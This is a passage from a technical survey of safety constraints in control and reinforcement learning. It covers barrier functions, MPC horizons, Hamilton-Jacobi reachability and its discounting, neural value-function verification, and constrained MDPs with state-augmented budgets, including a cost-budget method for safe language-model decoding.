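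They compared the three designs on a system with position, speed and acceleration, whose input changes the acceleration at a rate of at most 1 m/s³. The position had to stay at or below zero, and all planners looked eight steps of 0.1 s ahead. Over a grid of starting states and for α between 0.05 and 0.20, the relaxed planner had a solution wherever the others did, and also in some states where they didn't. In runs starting at −2 m with zero speed and an acceleration of 1 m/s², it was the only planner with a solution at α = 0.05. At the three larger values of α, the planner with the single multi-step condition no longer had a solution after about five seconds.

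Zeng and colleagues conclude that the relaxation resolves the tradeoff, because reducing α makes the robot more cautious without removing any feasible state. They also note that the relaxed constraint has the same feasible region as a plain distance constraint. The regions match because the planner can set every ωᵢ to zero, which leaves only B ≤ 0 at each of the M steps.

The relaxed constraint therefore permits exactly the same policies as the pointwise constraint B ≤ 0 over those steps, so its endlessly feasible region is no larger. The penalty can still steer the planner towards safer choices, as it did in the runs, but this protection depends on the objective.

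From some of the additional feasible states, the system cannot stay safe indefinitely. Starting at −2 m with a speed of 1 m/s and an acceleration of 2 m/s², it can stay below zero for the eight steps the planner checks. But even with the strongest correction, it travels more than nine metres before its speed falls to zero. Zeng and colleagues only hypothesise that repeated planning keeps the system safe, and they leave the proof of recursive feasibility to later work.

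### A barrier at the end of the plan

Dokania and Nakka (2026), in *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC*, apply the barrier only to the last predicted state and require the earlier ones merely to avoid the obstacle:

h(xᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 0, 1, …, N − 1, and B(x_N) ≤ 0.

The set B ≤ 0 is thus a terminal set, so the planner is recursively feasible and its feasible region grows with N.

If the designer instead imposes a valid barrier at every step, looking further ahead doesn't help. Dokania and Nakka prove this for the condition B ≤ 0. Once the first predicted state satisfies the condition, the system can keep satisfying it for any number of further steps, so constraining those steps too doesn't change which first actions are allowed.

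The difference is large for the car with the overly strict function B = −d + 0.5v². A condition B ≤ 0 on the present state requires the car to be at least 50 m from the wall at 10 m/s. A terminal condition requires only enough room to brake for N steps and then satisfy B ≤ 0 at the lower speed. The region B ≤ 0 is not control invariant below 0.2 m/s, but the car overshoots the wall by at most 5 mm there.

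| Horizon N | Speed after N steps of full braking | Least distance at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 m/s | 41.5 m |
| 5 | 5 m/s | 16.5 m |
| 8 | 2 m/s | 7.2 m |
| 10 | 0 m/s | 5.5 m |

At N = 10, the poor barrier gives the exact stopping distance. Inside the region, the planner can also let the car coast for another step as late as 6.9 m. The barrier constraint does not require every plan to end at rest, unlike the standstill constraint, which slowed the car from 100 m away.

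Dokania and Nakka tested the method on a simulated unicycle with an obstacle of radius 1 m. Their barrier requires a clearance of v²/2 metres, the distance needed to stop at 1 m/s², whichever way the unicycle is heading. It therefore rejects many states in which the unicycle is driving past or away from the obstacle. For each setting, they sampled 10,000 positions in a 5 m by 5 m square. In case 1 the unicycle moved at 1 m/s without turning, and in case 2 it moved at 1.5 m/s while turning at 2 rad/s.

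| Constraint | Horizon N | Feasible, case 1 | Feasible, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier at every step | 2 to 21 | 72.4% | 44.4% |
| Barrier at the last step | 2 | 74.0% | 48.2% |
| Barrier at the last step | 6 | 79.8% | 61.0% |
| Barrier at the last step | 11 | 83.0% | 72.5% |
| Barrier at the last step | 21 | 84.2% | 79.7% |

At N = 21, the number of infeasible positions was lower by a factor of 1.74 in case 1 and 2.73 in case 2. These factors understate the improvement because they include about 1,260 sampled positions inside the obstacle, where no constraint can help. Excluding those positions from both counts, the reduction in case 1 is from about 1,500 to just over 300.

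A second test measured how freely the unicycle could move inside the region. It had to follow a circle at 0.69 m/s, passing 0.1 m from the obstacle. At that speed, the barrier requires a distance of 0.24 m. With horizons of 30 and 40 steps, the terminal version followed the circle. The version with the barrier at every step stayed too far out or moved too slowly.

Dokania and Nakka also compare their constraint with a design that applies barrier conditions to the last two predicted states. In their example, an object at position 0.1 moves towards a limit at 0 with speed 0.7. Its input may not exceed 1.5 in either direction, its speed may not exceed 0.75, and the barrier requires a position of at least 0.2. With a horizon of two one-second steps, the two-state design has no solution, because reaching 0.2 in one step would take an input of 1.6. The terminal design has a solution, because only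 the second predicted position must reach 0.2. Their printed solution exceeds the speed limit by 0.05, but a first input of 1.45 followed by zero meets every limit and leads to positions 0.125 and 0.875.

The longer horizon requires the extra computation that a one-step constraint avoids. The designer can get the same region from a single step only with a barrier function whose region is already close to X*. Yang and colleagues note that neither barrier functions nor safety indices generally provide a way to compute X*, and that tuning either to cover X* typically requires another tool, such as reachability analysis.

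## Compressing an infinite trajectory into one number

Reachability analysis derives such a region from the system by giving each state one number that summarizes its whole future. Yang and colleagues call this *constraint aggregation*. A single function F replaces infinitely many pointwise constraints, and F(x) ≤ 0 holds exactly when the trajectory from x never breaks the task constraint. F is a *feasibility function*, meaning the states with F(x) ≤ 0 form a region where some policy can keep the system safe. Barrier functions and safety indices are feasibility functions too, but the designer has to choose their form and then check it. The definition of F fixes its value at every state, so the difficulty is computing it.

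### Three functions with the same zero

Let x′ be the state that follows x under a policy π. Let c(x) be 1 if h(x) > 0 and 0 otherwise, and let the *discount factor* γ be between 0 and 1.

The *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability function* is the worst value of h along the trajectory:

F(x) = the largest h(xₜ) over all t ≥ 0.

The largest value is at most zero exactly when all the values are. It occurs either at x itself or somewhere from x′ onwards, so

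F(x) = max{h(x), F(x′)}.

The name comes from continuous time, where F solves a partial differential equation of the Hamilton-Jacobi type.

The *cost value function* adds up the violations and gives later ones less weight:

F(x) = c(x₀) + γc(x₁) + γ²c(x₂) + …, which gives F(x) = c(x) + γF(x′).

No term is negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero.

The *constraint decay function* depends only on the number of steps N before the first violation:

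F(x) = γᴺ, which gives F(x) = c(x) + (1 − c(x))γF(x′).

Let N be the number of steps until the first violation. The quantity γ^N equals 1 if the current state violates the constraint and γ if the first violation occurs at the next step. It is positive for every finite N and zero only if the trajectory never violates the constraint.

For the braking car at 10 m/s under full braking, with γ = 0.99, the three functions have these values:

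| Distance from the wall | Reachability function | Cost value function | Constraint decay function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.5 | 96.1 | 0.961 |
| 5.4 m | 0.1 | 90.4 | 0.904 |
| 5.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8.0 m | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The model lets the car continue past the wall, so once a violation starts it never ends. All three functions put the boundary at 5.5 m. The reachability function passes through zero gradually and gives the safety margin at safe states, while the other two jump at the boundary and are zero at every safe state. Yang and colleagues therefore prefer the reachability function where h is a continuous quantity such as a distance.

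If the controller can choose its actions, F(x′) becomes the lowest value that any action achieves:

F*(x) = max{h(x), min F*(x′) over all actions}.

If we start from F = h and apply this equation n times, we get a function whose safe region is C(n), the set of states that can stay acceptable for n steps. This is the same elimination procedure, with numbers instead of yes-or-no answers.

However, the minimum has to exist. If the drone can load any number N of battery units before take-off, it can make γᴺ arbitrarily small. The infimum on the charging pad is then zero, which wrongly suggests that the pad is safe, even though every load ends in a crash. The reachability function avoids this error because a crash has the same positive h whenever it happens.

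### Whose future the function describes

A designer can build two different constraints from any of these functions. One uses the function of the policy that the planner or learner is still choosing:

F^π(x₀) ≤ 0.

This constraint applies only to the present state, but it permits exactly the policies that stay safe forever. The initially feasible region I and the endlessly feasible region E therefore both equal the maximum safe set X*. The constraint restates the task constraint, and much of the difficulty remains because F^π changes whenever π does. Yang and colleagues note that learners usually estimate F^π from another policy's trajectories, weighted to correct for the difference between the policies.

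The other constraint uses the function of a fixed policy πₖ, for example the one from the previous round of training:

Fᵏ(x₀) ≤ 0 and Fᵏ(x₁) ≤ 0.

Now the learner only has to check where its next action leads. Following πₖ from a state with Fᵏ ≤ 0 keeps Fᵏ ≤ 0, so these states form a control invariant set. I and E both equal this set, by the argument for one-step constraints. It contains the states that πₖ can keep safe and may be much smaller than X*.

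If πₖ brakes the car at only 5 m/s², for example, the constraint rejects a car at 8 m moving at 10 m/s, even though the planner could brake harder. But a new policy that always picks the action with the lowest Fᵏ(x₁) brakes fully, and its region is all of X*. Most systems need more than one round. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that the regions grow until they reach X* if each new policy is suitably chosen.

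### The reachability constraint on the car

In the tutorial's experiment, the fixed policy is full braking and the function is

F = −d + v²/20.

With MPC, I and E both matched the X* that Yang and colleagues had drawn. This F is identical to their barrier function with k = 0.05, but the car kept its speed for longer. This is because the reachability constraint requires only F(x₁) ≤ 0 and does not limit how fast the margin shrinks.

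It also inherits that function's error at the boundary, so it accepts some cars that can no longer stop. For whole-number speeds the exact function is

F = −d + v(v + 1)/20.

If a car coasts for as long as this version permits, it has to start braking at the same place and just as hard as it would under the safety filter with the eleven-step plan. Once F is known, a one-step check can replace the long plan.

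### Why the reachability equation needs a discount

Few systems have a formula for F, and solving the equation on a grid soon takes too much computation as the number of variables grows. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) used 81 grid points per variable for a problem with three variables, or about 530,000 points. The same spacing would require 280 billion points for six variables and more than 10²⁴ for thirteen.

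A learner instead adjusts a neural network until both sides of the recursive equation agree at sampled states. But the undiscounted reachability equation has more than one solution, so a network can satisfy it and still be wrong. For example, if h never exceeds 100, the constant function F = 100 satisfies F(x) = max{h(x), F(x′)} everywhere, yet it labels every state unsafe. Any solution must be at least h(x) and at least F(x′), so it is at least as large as h at every later state. The true function is therefore the smallest solution, and all the others are too cautious.

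This happens because the update is not a *contraction*, meaning an update that always brings any two candidate functions closer together by at least a fixed factor. A contraction has a single solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting point. The equations for the cost value and constraint decay functions are contractions because γ multiplies F(x′). According to *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Fisac and colleagues added a discount to the reachability equation in 2019 because it lacked this property. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues had also obtained a contraction with an earlier discounted formulation, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018).

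The discounted equation that Yang and colleagues take from Fisac's work is

F(x) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{h(x), F(x′)}.

Its solution never exceeds the undiscounted function, here called V. To prove this, take any function G that is nowhere above V and update it once. We have h(x) ≤ V(x), because V is the worst value from x onwards. We also have G(x′) ≤ V(x′) ≤ V(x), because the trajectory from x′ is part of the trajectory from x. The updated value is therefore at most

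(1 − γ)V(x) + γV(x) = V(x).

If we start with G = h, which is at most V at every state, then each updated G is also at most V. Repeated updates converge to F, so F ≤ V at every state.

Every state safe under π therefore still has F ≤ 0, but so do some lost states. The discount removes the overly cautious false solutions, but the solution it leaves is too permissive. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that the region where F ≤ 0 is not a valid safety guarantee, since V ≤ 0 is already the largest region the policy can keep safe.

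### The horizon inside the discount

Writing out the discounted equation shows where the error comes from. F(x₀) is the largest value, over all k ≥ 0, of

(1 − γ)(h(x₀) + γh(x₁) + … + γᵏ⁻¹h(xₖ₋₁)) + γᵏh(xₖ).

A violation k steps ahead has weight γᵏ, and the safe values before it lower the total. Suppose h is −1 for 69 steps, then jumps to 1 and stays there. With γ = 0.99, the jump has weight just under one half, so F is slightly negative and the state counts as safe. With 68 steps, F is slightly positive.

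For the car under full braking, h only rises, and F reduces to a weighted average of its future values. The least distance that this function accepts at 10 m/s is shorter than the true 5.5 m:

| Discount factor γ | Least distance accepted at 10 m/s |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.72 m |
| 0.99 | 5.28 m |
| 0.999 | 5.48 m |
| no discount | 5.50 m |

With γ = 0.9, the infinite-horizon function is more permissive than a five-step pointwise check, which requires a distance of 4.0 m. The accepted region also isn't control invariant. With γ = 0.99, a car at 5.3 m and 10 m/s is accepted (F < 0), but full braking takes it to 4.3 m and 9 m/s, which is rejected (F > 0).

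*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) notes that the discounted equation converges to the original one as γ approaches 1. How close to 1 γ has to be depends on how late a violation can occur and how much room the system has before it. A larger γ also weakens the contraction, which slows learning.

The cost value and constraint decay functions have no such error when computed exactly, since a violation at any distance leaves them above zero. But a network cannot output exact zeros. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, found that approximation error makes a learned decay function positive almost everywhere, so they treat values up to 0.1 as safe. With γ = 0.99,

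0.99²²⁹ = 0.1001 and 0.99²³⁰ = 0.0991,

so a learner with this tolerance cannot distinguish a first violation 230 or more steps away from no violation at all. With γ = 0.9 the limit is 22 steps.

At 0.1 s per step, 230 steps last 23 seconds. That is ample for the car, which hits the wall within ten steps if full braking from 10 m/s cannot save it. But a drone in the air with 300 units of charge and no way to recharge is certain to crash, and its decay function is only 0.049. Yang, Teh and colleagues state that their tolerance assumes an upper bound on the number of steps to a violation.

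Another form of discounting keeps the sign of the reachability function. It multiplies each future value by γᵗ before taking the largest:

F(x) = the largest γᵗh(xₜ), which gives F(x) = max{h(x), γF(x′)}.

Multiplying by a positive number cannot turn a violation into a safe value. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* that, in continuous time, an equation of this kind is a contraction whose only solution is the discounted function. They study reaching a target and note that avoiding a set works the same way.

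The exact sign still doesn't help a learner that estimates values only to within a tolerance. Over an infinite horizon with bounded h, γᵗh(xₜ) approaches zero, so every safe state has value zero, as with the decay function. A violation of size 1 that first occurs 230 steps ahead again moves the value less than 0.1 from zero. Most work uses the version that changes the sign. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert, calls the most frequently used equation a good approximation and contrasts it with an exact one that takes longer to converge.

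### Learned functions and the direction of their errors

On the unicycle task, Yang and colleagues had no formula, so they trained a network on Fisac's discounted equation alongside the policy. The plotted trajectories avoided the obstacle, and I and E were almost identical. Both were much larger than under the barrier function and close to the region of a long pointwise constraint, without having to plan that far ahead. These simulations used only one starting speed and heading, so the network could still label some lost states safe at other speeds or headings.

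Violations also become harder to learn from as a policy improves. Yang, Teh and colleagues call this the *safety paradox*: a safer policy produces fewer violations, and the learner needs violations to estimate F. In a random system they define the decay function as the average of γᴺ. Suppose a learner estimates it from K runs, and N has mean μ and standard deviation σ. They prove that the expected relative error is at most

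|ln γ|σ/√K + (ln γ)²σ²/γ^μ.

For γ = 0.99 and K = 100, the bound is 13 per cent if μ = 100 and σ = 20, and more than 300 per cent if μ = 300 and σ = 40. Under further assumptions, a safer policy has a larger σ at lost states far from a violation. The bound overstates the problem because its second term doesn't shrink with more runs, even though the average of the runs converges to the true value. The proposed remedy is a second policy that deliberately causes violations and that collects half of the samples once more than 95 per cent of states appear feasible.

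Givens and colleagues address the direction of the error. They start from DeepReach, which trains a network on the continuous-time reachability equation and penalises errors in both directions equally. An inequality guarantees that the value is cautious, but on their problems with six or more variables, DeepReach violated it at about half of the sampled states.

ConDR makes three changes. First, the network can only add a positive amount to h, so the learned F is never below h. Second, the training penalty is heavier for permissive errors and sets a target margin of ε on the cautious side. If the network met this target exactly, F would exceed the true value by at most ε times the horizon length. Third, another penalty stops the network from labelling every state unsafe. In a test without that penalty or the margin, the network labelled every state unsafe, and the filter built on it led to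 collisions in 35 per cent of runs, about twice the rate with no filter. (Givens and colleagues use the opposite sign for F, with unsafe states at or below zero.)

They used each learned function as a safety filter that takes over when F indicates danger. The table gives collision rates from starting states that they had not checked for safety, so some collisions may have been unavoidable.

| System | State variables | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
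|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative position | 3 | 26.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Two aircraft, absolute position | 6 | 18.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

The ConDR filter intervened about as often as the DeepReach filter, except on the quadrotor, where it took over in 1.4 per cent of steps, compared with 0.6 per cent for DeepReach. In the six-variable problem, some ConDR runs that started from states the grid solution had confirmed as safe still ended in a collision: 2.1 per cent against a simple pursuer and 7.8 per cent against a learned one.

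The functions also cover only one unit of time. They approximate the set of states that stay safe over that horizon, which is a continuous-time counterpart of C(n). A state that passes may still become unsafe later. Givens and colleagues bound the network's error by sampling 200,000 points. With 99.9 per cent confidence, the bound holds on 99 per cent of the sampled domain. They distinguish this guarantee from a formal certificate.

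### Proving that a learned region is safe

A proof does not require the network to solve the reachability equation exactly. For a given policy, Yang, Hu and colleagues check two conditions at every state:

- If F(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0.
- If F(x) ≤ 0, then F(x′) ≤ 0.

The first condition ensures that every state in the region is acceptable, and the second keeps the trajectory in the region forever. A network that satisfies both may misestimate the safety margin or exclude some safe states, but it never classifies a state as safe when a violation can no longer be avoided.

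The check is possible because a network of ReLU units, which output either their input or zero, is linear on each of many pieces. A *mixed-integer linear program* can use a variable that is 0 or 1 to represent which of the two each unit outputs. The solver then searches for a state that breaks a condition. If it proves that none exists, the region is valid.

Yang, Hu and colleagues first train the network on the discounted equation with γ = 0.9, which tends to give a region that is too large. A fast search then finds counterexamples in batches, and further training removes them. The slower solver runs only when this search finds almost nothing, and any counterexample the solver finds goes back into training. Without a correction, this process can shrink the region until it disappears, so they penalize the network for excluding acceptable states whose next state lies in the region.

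They verified networks for nine tasks with two to six state variables. Six of them show the range:

| Task | State variables | Final verification | Safe states kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 0.5 s | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3.9 s | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 11.6 s | 91% |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 171.5 s | 40% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 311.9 s | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 5.5 s | 40% |

A run in which the robot dog hit an obstacle shows why the check matters. An earlier, unverified network gave the starting state a negative value, which rose above zero during the run. The verified network gave positive values throughout.

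Each of these proofs covers one given policy, usually a simple linear controller, so the region can be smaller than X* even if it includes every state that this policy keeps safe. Where the dynamics or the constraint was nonlinear, Yang, Hu and colleagues replaced it with another network. The proof applies to that replacement, and the real system can still leave the region if the replacement is inaccurate. The percentages in the table are estimates from sampled trajectories of 100 steps, but the proofs do not depend on them.

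Two later works extend the approach. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) verifies functions that score a state and an action together, so the filter can check a proposed action without a model of the system. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) argues that sparse counterexamples correct the network only locally, and searches the state space for counterexamples more systematically.

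Neither removes the main obstacle to larger systems. Yang, Hu and colleagues note that the time to verify a network typically grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as does the computation a grid requires. In their experiments, verifying a fairly small network for a system with four variables could take more than two hours without their method for reducing the number of linear pieces.

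## Limits on the total cost of a trajectory

The cost value function adds up the violations along a trajectory, and the constraint requires that total to be zero. Most work in safe reinforcement learning allows a positive total and limits only its average over many runs. Ordinary learning algorithms can handle such a limit with little change. But the limit allows some states from which a violation is certain, and it does not restrict the total for any single run.

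### The constrained Markov decision process

A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities with which an action leads to each next state. A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, adds a cost c(x, u) that is never negative and a limit b, the *cost budget*. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

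E[c(x₀, u₀) + γc(x₁, u₁) + γ²c(x₂, u₂) + …] ≤ b.

Here E is the average over all runs the policy can produce, including those from different starting states. If the cost is 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise, with no discount, the sum is the number of violations.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say this form is popular because it resembles the reward, which is also a discounted sum. A learner can subtract λ times the cost from the reward and train on the difference with an ordinary algorithm. *Lagrangian* methods do this, raising λ while the average cost is above b and lowering λ while the average is below b.

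### The states a budget accepts

In a deterministic system, a state is feasible under a budget b if some policy starting from it has a total cost of at most b. Raising b can only add feasible states. If the cost is zero exactly when there is no violation, the feasible region at b = 0 is the maximum safe set X*, as with the cost value function. With a positive budget, states outside X* are also feasible if the total cost of their unavoidable violations is at most b. If the sum discounts later costs, violations that come late add less to this total, which can make more states feasible.

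Suppose the designer sets the trajectory's total cost equal to the braking car's speed, in metres per second, as it goes through the wall. Full braking then gives the lowest cost.

| Budget b | Least distance accepted at 10 m/s | Pointwise horizon that accepts the same distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 m | 10 steps |
| 1 | 5.4 m | 9 steps |
| 3 | 4.9 m | 7 steps |
| 5 | 4.0 m | 5 steps |
| 9 | 1.0 m | 1 step |

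At this speed, a budget of 5 accepts the same cars as a five-step check, including a car at 4 m that is certain to crash.

The effect on the endlessly feasible region E is more drastic. A policy that meets the task constraint has zero cost, so a budget is weaker than the task constraint, and the containment theorem applies as long as the designer also requires the present state to be acceptable. For any moving car in X* and any positive budget b, one permitted plan is to slow to a speed of b and then coast through the wall. E therefore contains only cars that have already stopped, whereas at b = 0 it is all of X*. A controller need not choose that plan, but one that brakes as little as the constraint allows will use up the budget.

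### What an average hides

Nine trajectories with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 250 average 25, so together they meet a limit of 25 on average cost. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports results close to this case. Its algorithm, FCPO, improves on constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard method from 2017. CPO changes the policy in small steps, and a step has a solution only if some nearby policy is within the limit. FCPO replaces the hard limit with a penalty on the excess, so every step has a solution. In this paper, "feasible" describes policies whose average cost is within the limit, not states that can stay safe.

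Sun and colleagues compared five algorithms on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. They tested each trained policy with ten new random seeds and counted it as safe if its mean cost was below the limit. FCPO met this criterion in six tasks and earned the highest reward in each. The table gives the mean cost and standard deviation for four of the eight tasks.

| Task | CPO | FCPO |
|---|---|---|
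| PointCircle | 15.02 ± 59.23 | 13.70 ± 23.15 |
| PointGoal | 26.45 ± 26.08 | 29.80 ± 25.97 |
| SafetyAnt | 14.32 ± 5.72 | 17.12 ± 7.97 |
| SafetyHumanoid | 0.16 ± 0.31 | 5.92 ± 7.76 |

In PointCircle, CPO counts as safe, with a mean cost of 15.02. But if M is the highest cost of any run, the variance is at most 15.02 × (M − 15.02). The standard deviation is 59.23, so M must be above 200, which is more than eight times the limit. The same calculation for FCPO gives a highest cost of roughly twice the limit or more.

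An average can hide this even when nothing is random, because it is also taken over starting states. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained policies to balance a double pendulum with a budget of 40. CPO and a Lagrangian method learned to prioritize the task from some starting states and safety from others. Both met the limit on average, but the costs of individual trajectories varied widely.

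### An allowance that renews itself

A planner that replans at every step has a further problem, because a budget written into its planning problem starts out full each time.

Suppose a pump controller plans 24 hours ahead and may exceed the rated pressure for one hour per plan. High pressure raises output, and earlier output is worth slightly more, so the best plan uses the allowance in the first hour. The controller carries out that hour, then plans again with a new allowance and uses it immediately. The pump therefore exceeds its rated pressure every hour, even though each plan contains only one hour of violation.

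Requiring the current state to be acceptable would not fix the design, because no plan could meet that requirement after the first violation. The controller would be stuck as soon as it used its allowance for violations.

### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

The remedy of Sootla and colleagues is to make the unspent budget part of the state. They add a number z, which starts at b and changes with each cost:

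z₀ = b and zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − c(xₜ, uₜ))/γ.

The constraint is then zₜ ≥ 0 at every step. Costs are never negative, so the accumulated cost never falls, and a trajectory stays within its total budget if and only if it is within that budget at every step. The limit on the whole trajectory thus becomes a pointwise constraint on the enlarged state (x, z). The pump controller has z = 0 after its first hour at high pressure, and replanning doesn't increase it.

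Dividing the remaining budget by γ at each step converts it to that step's value. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 25 that stays unused for 100 steps grows to about 68, so a discounted budget allows more harm later in the trajectory than at the start. Sootla and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by setting γ to 1 for the safety cost.

In a deterministic system, the maximum safe set of the enlarged system consists of the pairs (x, z) for which the least total cost from x is at most the remaining budget z. A short check on z can therefore accept an unsafe state, just as a short check on distance can. For example, a car 3 m from the wall at 10 m/s with a budget of 5 goes through the wall at 7 m/s even under full braking. But z stays at 5 for three steps before dropping to −2, so a three-step check accepts the car.

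The learner has to predict such losses. Sootla and colleagues replace the task cost with a large fixed penalty wherever z is negative, and the learned value function passes this penalty back to earlier states. Only the simulated environment changes, so the method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. They prove that with an infinite penalty, an optimal policy of finite cost stays within the budget *almost surely* (with probability one). Training uses a finite penalty, which only approximates this guarantee.

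The method was added to three algorithms and tested on a pendulum swing-up task with a budget of 30. Each algorithm was trained five times, and each resulting policy was evaluated on 100 trajectories. All trajectories of the modified algorithms stayed within the budget, while CPO and the Lagrangian versions exceeded it in some. Even so, 500 trajectories without a violation for each algorithm are compatible with a violation probability of up to about 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In a harder navigation task with 46 state variables, a few trajectories of the modified algorithm exceeded the budget of 20. CPO and the Lagrangian method performed better on average but regularly exceeded the budget.

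The policy also needs z as an input. When Sootla and colleagues removed z from the state in the double-pendulum task, the policy left much of its budget unused and performed markedly worse. With z in the state, one policy can work for many budgets, and they trained such a policy by drawing the starting budget at random between 5 and 100.

If a system never stops, a finite budget for its total undiscounted cost allows only finitely many violations of equal cost, so a designer may prefer to limit the average cost per step. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) applies state augmentation to such endless tasks.

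### A budget for a language model's answer

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the same construction to text. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). A separately trained model assigns a cost to harmful text while the answer is still incomplete, and z tracks what remains of a budget of 10.

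The InferenceGuard method leaves the language model unchanged. It samples several short continuations and heavily penalizes any that have used up the budget. A small trained network can also predict which continuations will use it up later. The search then extends the best candidates and repeats until the answer is complete.

On a standard set of test prompts, 91.04 per cent of answers from Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, stayed within the budget, compared with 100 per cent for the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. Lagrangian versions of competing methods could have a reasonable average cost, but each exceeded the budget in some answers.

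The theorem behind InferenceGuard guarantees safety with probability one if the policy is optimal and has a finite cost. A search through a limited number of samples may not find such a policy, so the theorem is consistent with the finding that about 9 per cent of Alpaca's answers broke the limit. Such percentages also depend on the cost model, because harmful text that it fails to detect adds nothing to the total cost.

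Ji and colleagues found that adding z to two methods that choose one token at a time was ineffective. z had no influence on the choice until it became negative, and by then the answer could not recover. InferenceGuard compares longer continuations to avoid this problem, which the car at 3 m also has.

### Limiting the worst step

A budget allows one very bad step if the others are good enough. To prevent this, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the expected cost of the worst step. A separate constraint for each step would be expensive, because by their estimate the computation grows almost with the cube of the number of steps. They therefore carry the highest cost so far, M, in the state and charge only increases:

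D = max(c − M, 0).

If the costs of five steps are 0, 3, 1, 5 and 2, the charges are 0, 3, 0, 2 and 0, which add up to 5, the cost of the worst step. Because that cost is now a sum, Zhao and colleagues can adapt the methods that CPO uses for cumulative costs.

They show that any policy whose expected cost is at most w at every step also meets a cumulative budget of

w(1 − γᴴ⁺¹)/(1 − γ),

where H is the last step. For a long episode with γ = 0.99, this is about 100w. The reverse does not hold, because a policy could spend the whole budget in one step.

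A limit on the expected cost of a run's worst step is stricter than separate limits on each step's expected cost, although Zhao and colleagues treat the first as a rewriting of the second. If every run has a cost of 1 at one of ten steps, chosen at random, and no cost at the others, each step has an expected cost of 0.1, but the expected cost of the worst step is 1. Both kinds of limit are still averages over runs, so they can allow a rare bad run, as a cumulative budget can. A successor, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), instead bounds the worst step's cost with high probability.

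Zhao and colleagues compared their algorithm, SCPO, with eight others, including CPO, a Lagrangian method and two that correct unsafe actions. Simulated robots, including a drone, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, had to reach a goal without entering hazards or hitting pillars. All the safe algorithms had a cost limit of 0. In the tasks with the four-legged robot, a two-legged walker and the simpler robots, SCPO was the only algorithm that brought the cost per episode close to zero without losing reward.

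With non-negative costs and a limit of 0, a worst-step limit and a cumulative limit permit exactly the same policies, those that never incur a cost. The experiment therefore compares how well the algorithms enforce the same requirement, and its results do not show that a worst-step limit is the better constraint. SCPO did not enforce the requirement perfectly either. In one test with eight hazards, its expected worst cost during training was between 0.01 and 0.05.

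In the humanoid task, SCPO had the lowest cost per step but a higher cost per episode than several competitors. Zhao and colleagues explain that it took longer routes around the hazards, which made the episodes longer. A designer who cares about total exposure could reasonably prefer one of those competitors.

### How the formulations relate

Wachi and colleagues compare seven common constraints and show that both kinds of limit on total cost can be written as limits on single steps.

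| Limit on the total | Equivalent limit on each step | Threshold at that step |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cost at most b | Average cost of the step | Average budget left under the policy |
| Total cost at most b in every run | Cost of the step in every run | Budget left in that run |

The thresholds cannot be fixed in advance. Suppose the total cost over two steps may be at most 1. To allow both (1, 0) and (0, 1), each step's threshold must be at least 1, but fixed thresholds of 1 would also allow costs of (1, 1), which total 2. In the first row, the threshold depends on the policy's expected cost, so it changes whenever the learner changes the policy. In the second row, the threshold is the number z that Sootla and colleagues include in the state.

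The survey also covers limits on how often the system enters unsafe states. These are cumulative budgets in which each visit has a cost of 1, and without discounting they also limit the probability of any visit at all. Wachi and colleagues note that requiring a constraint to hold in every run usually gives more safety but less reward than requiring it to hold on average. They advise choosing between the two based on how much safety the application needs.

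### Where a budget is the better constraint

For some harms, the total matters most. Suppose a technician may receive at most 20 units of radiation in a year of 200 working days. A fixed daily limit of 0.1 units would guarantee this, but it would forbid a single repair that exposes the technician to 1 unit, even in a year with no other exposure. A limit of 20 units on the year's total would allow the repair. A daily limit of 1 unit would also allow it, but the year's total could then reach 200 units.

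A budget can also let a controller find a plan when no safe one exists. At 5.4 m from the wall and 10 m/s, a planner that tolerates no violation has no solution. With a budget of 1, it can plan to brake fully and hit the wall at 1 m/s. From 3 m, the smallest budget with a solution is 7. A designer can therefore keep the budget at zero wherever a safe plan exists and otherwise use the smallest budget that has a solution. The car then still brakes as hard as it can when it cannot avoid a crash.

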